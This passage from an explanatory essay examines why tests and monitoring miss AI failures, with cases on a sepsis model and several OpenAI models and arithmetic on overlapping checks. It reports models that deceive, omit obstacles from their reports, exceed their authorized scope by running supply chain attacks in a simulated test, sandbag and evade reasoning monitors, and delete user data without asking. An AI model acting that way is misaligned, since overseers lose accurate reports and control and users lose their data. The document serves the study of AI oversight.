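An older case from medicine went unnoticed for much longer. Epic Systems, an American medical-records software company, supplied hospitals with a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published an independent test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's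 hospital in 2018 and 2019.

One common measure of a sepsis-prediction model is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, Epic's sepsis model would have raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, and the patient developed sepsis in 843 of them, or 12 per cent. Nurses would have had to deal with about seven false alarms for every correct one. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent.

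Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use, and had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. It had also made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that uses the order as an input can score well without giving her any new information.

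Hospitals could use the model without any outside test, whereas New York City requires one, however weak, before an employer uses hiring software.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Public examples of tests that stopped a release are rarer. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do without checking back.

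The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the article does not name. The model had improved in being less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to balance this persistence against staying within limits. The shop has the same problem because it wants an agent that keeps trying to help a customer but does not use a stray password when that is the only option left.

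In this case a test gave a bad result and managers acted on it. Nobody can say how much harm they prevented, because no customer ever used the model. They made the decision after a summer of breaches, when another incident would have been unusually damaging for OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do in a year with fewer incidents.

OpenAI launched a successor seven weeks later, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The press reports on the cancelled model give no rates for this fault,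 so it is unclear whether it became milder or OpenAI tolerated more of it.

### AISI's finding on GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is a mixed case. AISI tested the model before its release on 3 September 2026, giving it a security task with a limited scope in a simulated environment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on software projects outside that scope in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and the still older GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra also deceived the simulated projects' developers. The attacks could not reach any real system, and the testers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

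The instructions may explain some of these attacks. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but the model still occasionally completed an attack. According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

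According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's system card described outside tests that had found this behaviour, but its launch announcement did not mention the tests. Socket sells security software for open source projects. AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

OpenAI's launch figures gave the opposite impression. Socket quotes the company as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both sets of figures can be correct if the tests used different situations. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how a honeypot test, which tempts the model to misbehave, related to the model's training and to the Hugging Face attack. A perfect score would be less convincing if the model had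 trained on similar situations. The revised card also warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

It is hard to identify anything AISI's finding changed. OpenAI released the model with filters designed to block such attacks and with automatic monitoring whenever the model uses tools, but the card says OpenAI based the design of this monitoring on its experience using the model internally. The finding was still useful to any customer who read it and decided to give the model fewer permissions.

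AISI concluded that information from earlier incidents is valuable for designing such tests, and that finding failures no previous model has shown remains an open problem.

### Why the checks missed them

The three missed failures had several causes each.

| Case | No test existed | A test gave the wrong answer | Someone overruled a warning | Conditions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Nothing in the release process measured sycophancy | The A/B test counted approval as success | OpenAI released the update despite some testers' unease | |
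| Anthropic's bugs | No release test looked for stray characters | Benchmarks did not capture the damage | | A traffic change sent more requests to the wrong servers |
| Epic sepsis model | | Epic's figures were far better than Michigan's | | The hospitals and their patients differed from those in Epic's data |

Calculator hacking belongs in the first column because OpenAI had no test for it. The Hugging Face attack belongs in the third column because staff had let a suspicious run continue two weeks earlier.

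A missing test is often the easiest cause of a missed failure to fix, because the failure provides the first test case. Before deploying a change, Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters and OpenAI checks for sycophancy. These checks may not catch the next failure, which could be of a different kind.

Unit tests, sandboxing and third-party audits can all produce wrong results, which can do more damage than a missing test because they give people confidence. Simple mistakes can cause them. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test.

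Overruled warnings are harder to judge than they seem in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't reported how often its expert testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they felt uneasy about half of all updates, the company could reasonably have ignored their unease. The shop's manager had a much clearer warning in November, when the agent failed a test that the shop's own policy required it to pass.

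A model that has passed a valid test can still fail when conditions change. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the model was producing spurious alerts.

### The arithmetic of layers

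Developers rarely rely on a single check. Suppose the shop's unit tests miss 30 per cent of failures, its sandbox trials 20 per cent and its auditor 10 per cent. If the checks are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the share that gets past all three is

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent.

If the blind spots overlap completely, the other two checks also miss every failure that the auditor misses, and the combined miss rate is 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 failures, 100 would reach customers instead of six. The combined miss rate can also be lower than 0.6 per cent. If no failure fell into more than one blind spot, the three checks together would catch everything.

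Even a modest overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose none of the checks looks for a kind of failure that makes up 5 per cent of the total, and the checks are independent for the rest. To reach its overall rate of 30 per cent, the first check must miss 25 of the other 95 failures in every hundred. The second must miss 15 and the third 5. The share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × (25/95) × (15/95) × (5/95) ≈ 5.2 per cent.

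Nearly all of the missed failures are ones that neither unit tests nor sandbox trials can detect. The shop could double the number of both and still miss almost as many. It would do better to add a different kind of check, such as reading complaints from real customers.

A check also helps only if someone acts on what it finds. If managers ignore half of the auditor's warnings, the share of failures she does not stop rises from 10 per cent to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 55 per cent. With three independent checks, 3.3 per cent of failures would then reach customers, more than five times the previous share.

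The checks in these cases seem to have shared blind spots rather than failing independently. OpenAI used people's approval both to train GPT-4o and to test it. Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and canary groups were all poor at detecting a fault that affected a small share of requests. Hospitals that relied on Epic's figures all shared a single check. GPT-4o's expert testers were the exception. They noticed something that the numbers had not shown, but their doubts couldn't block the release.

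However, these cases are a biased sample, because a failure becomes a well-known miss only if it gets past every check. Six in a thousand failures would do so even if the checks were independent. Nobody has published the much longer list of failures that a second or third check caught. The shared causes of the misses are therefore better evidence of overlap than the misses themselves.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption of independence more directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran all the versions on a million inputs. Each version was fairly reliable, but on 1,255 inputs at least two failed together, far more than independence would predict. People working separately tended to get the same difficult cases wrong. Test writers, sandbox engineers and auditors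 may do the same, especially if they all use the same language model to write and grade their tests.

### Monitoring after release

After release, a company can monitor how its system responds to real users. This check misses different failures from pre-release tests because it covers real messages and the deployed version of the system. The sample also soon outgrows the test set. If a shop's agent receives 300 messages a day, it handles more than 1,000 in four days. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 messages has a 90 per cent chance of escaping a 1,000-case test, but the shop can expect about three such failures in the first 100 days.

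The shop benefits only if someone recognises those failures. If its monitoring detects a share d of them, an average of 1/d failures occur up to and including the first one detected. That is two failures at 50 per cent and 20 at 5 per cent. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within three days of starting the release. Anthropic took about four weeks to reverse the first of its bugs, and hospitals used the sepsis model for years before it had a thorough outside test.

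Users don't always report failures, and some never notice them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method OpenAI uses to look for failures it hasn't identified in advance. A language model searches past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, then checks whether the assistant caused it. Conversations with such a decline were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models.

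In one case, the assistant promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. In another, the user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, and the assistant's code deleted entire rows without asking or making a backup. The mistake became clear only after the user had run the code and lost the data.

This method would probably have missed much of GPT-4o's sycophancy, as the A/B test did, because it searches for worsening moods and flattery tends to improve a user's mood. It also covers only people whose settings let OpenAI use their data. A developer therefore needs several kinds of monitoring, including some that don't depend on how users feel. The shop, for example, could compare every refund with the order record and have staff read 50 random conversations a week.

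Monitoring tool-using agents often depends on reading their written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being noticed, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI also found that the model breaks safety restrictions less often overall. But thezvi quotes the system card of GPT-6.2 Astra as reporting that it is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of recognising evaluations. If a model can do both, tests and monitoring could miss the same failures.

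Monitoring also helps more when the company can undo a failure. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within a day, but it couldn't take back the advice people had already followed. The shop can keep the previous version of its agent ready and delay each refund by an hour so that an automatic check can stop a wrong payment. It can't do this with a false promise, because the customer reads the reply as soon as the agent sends it.
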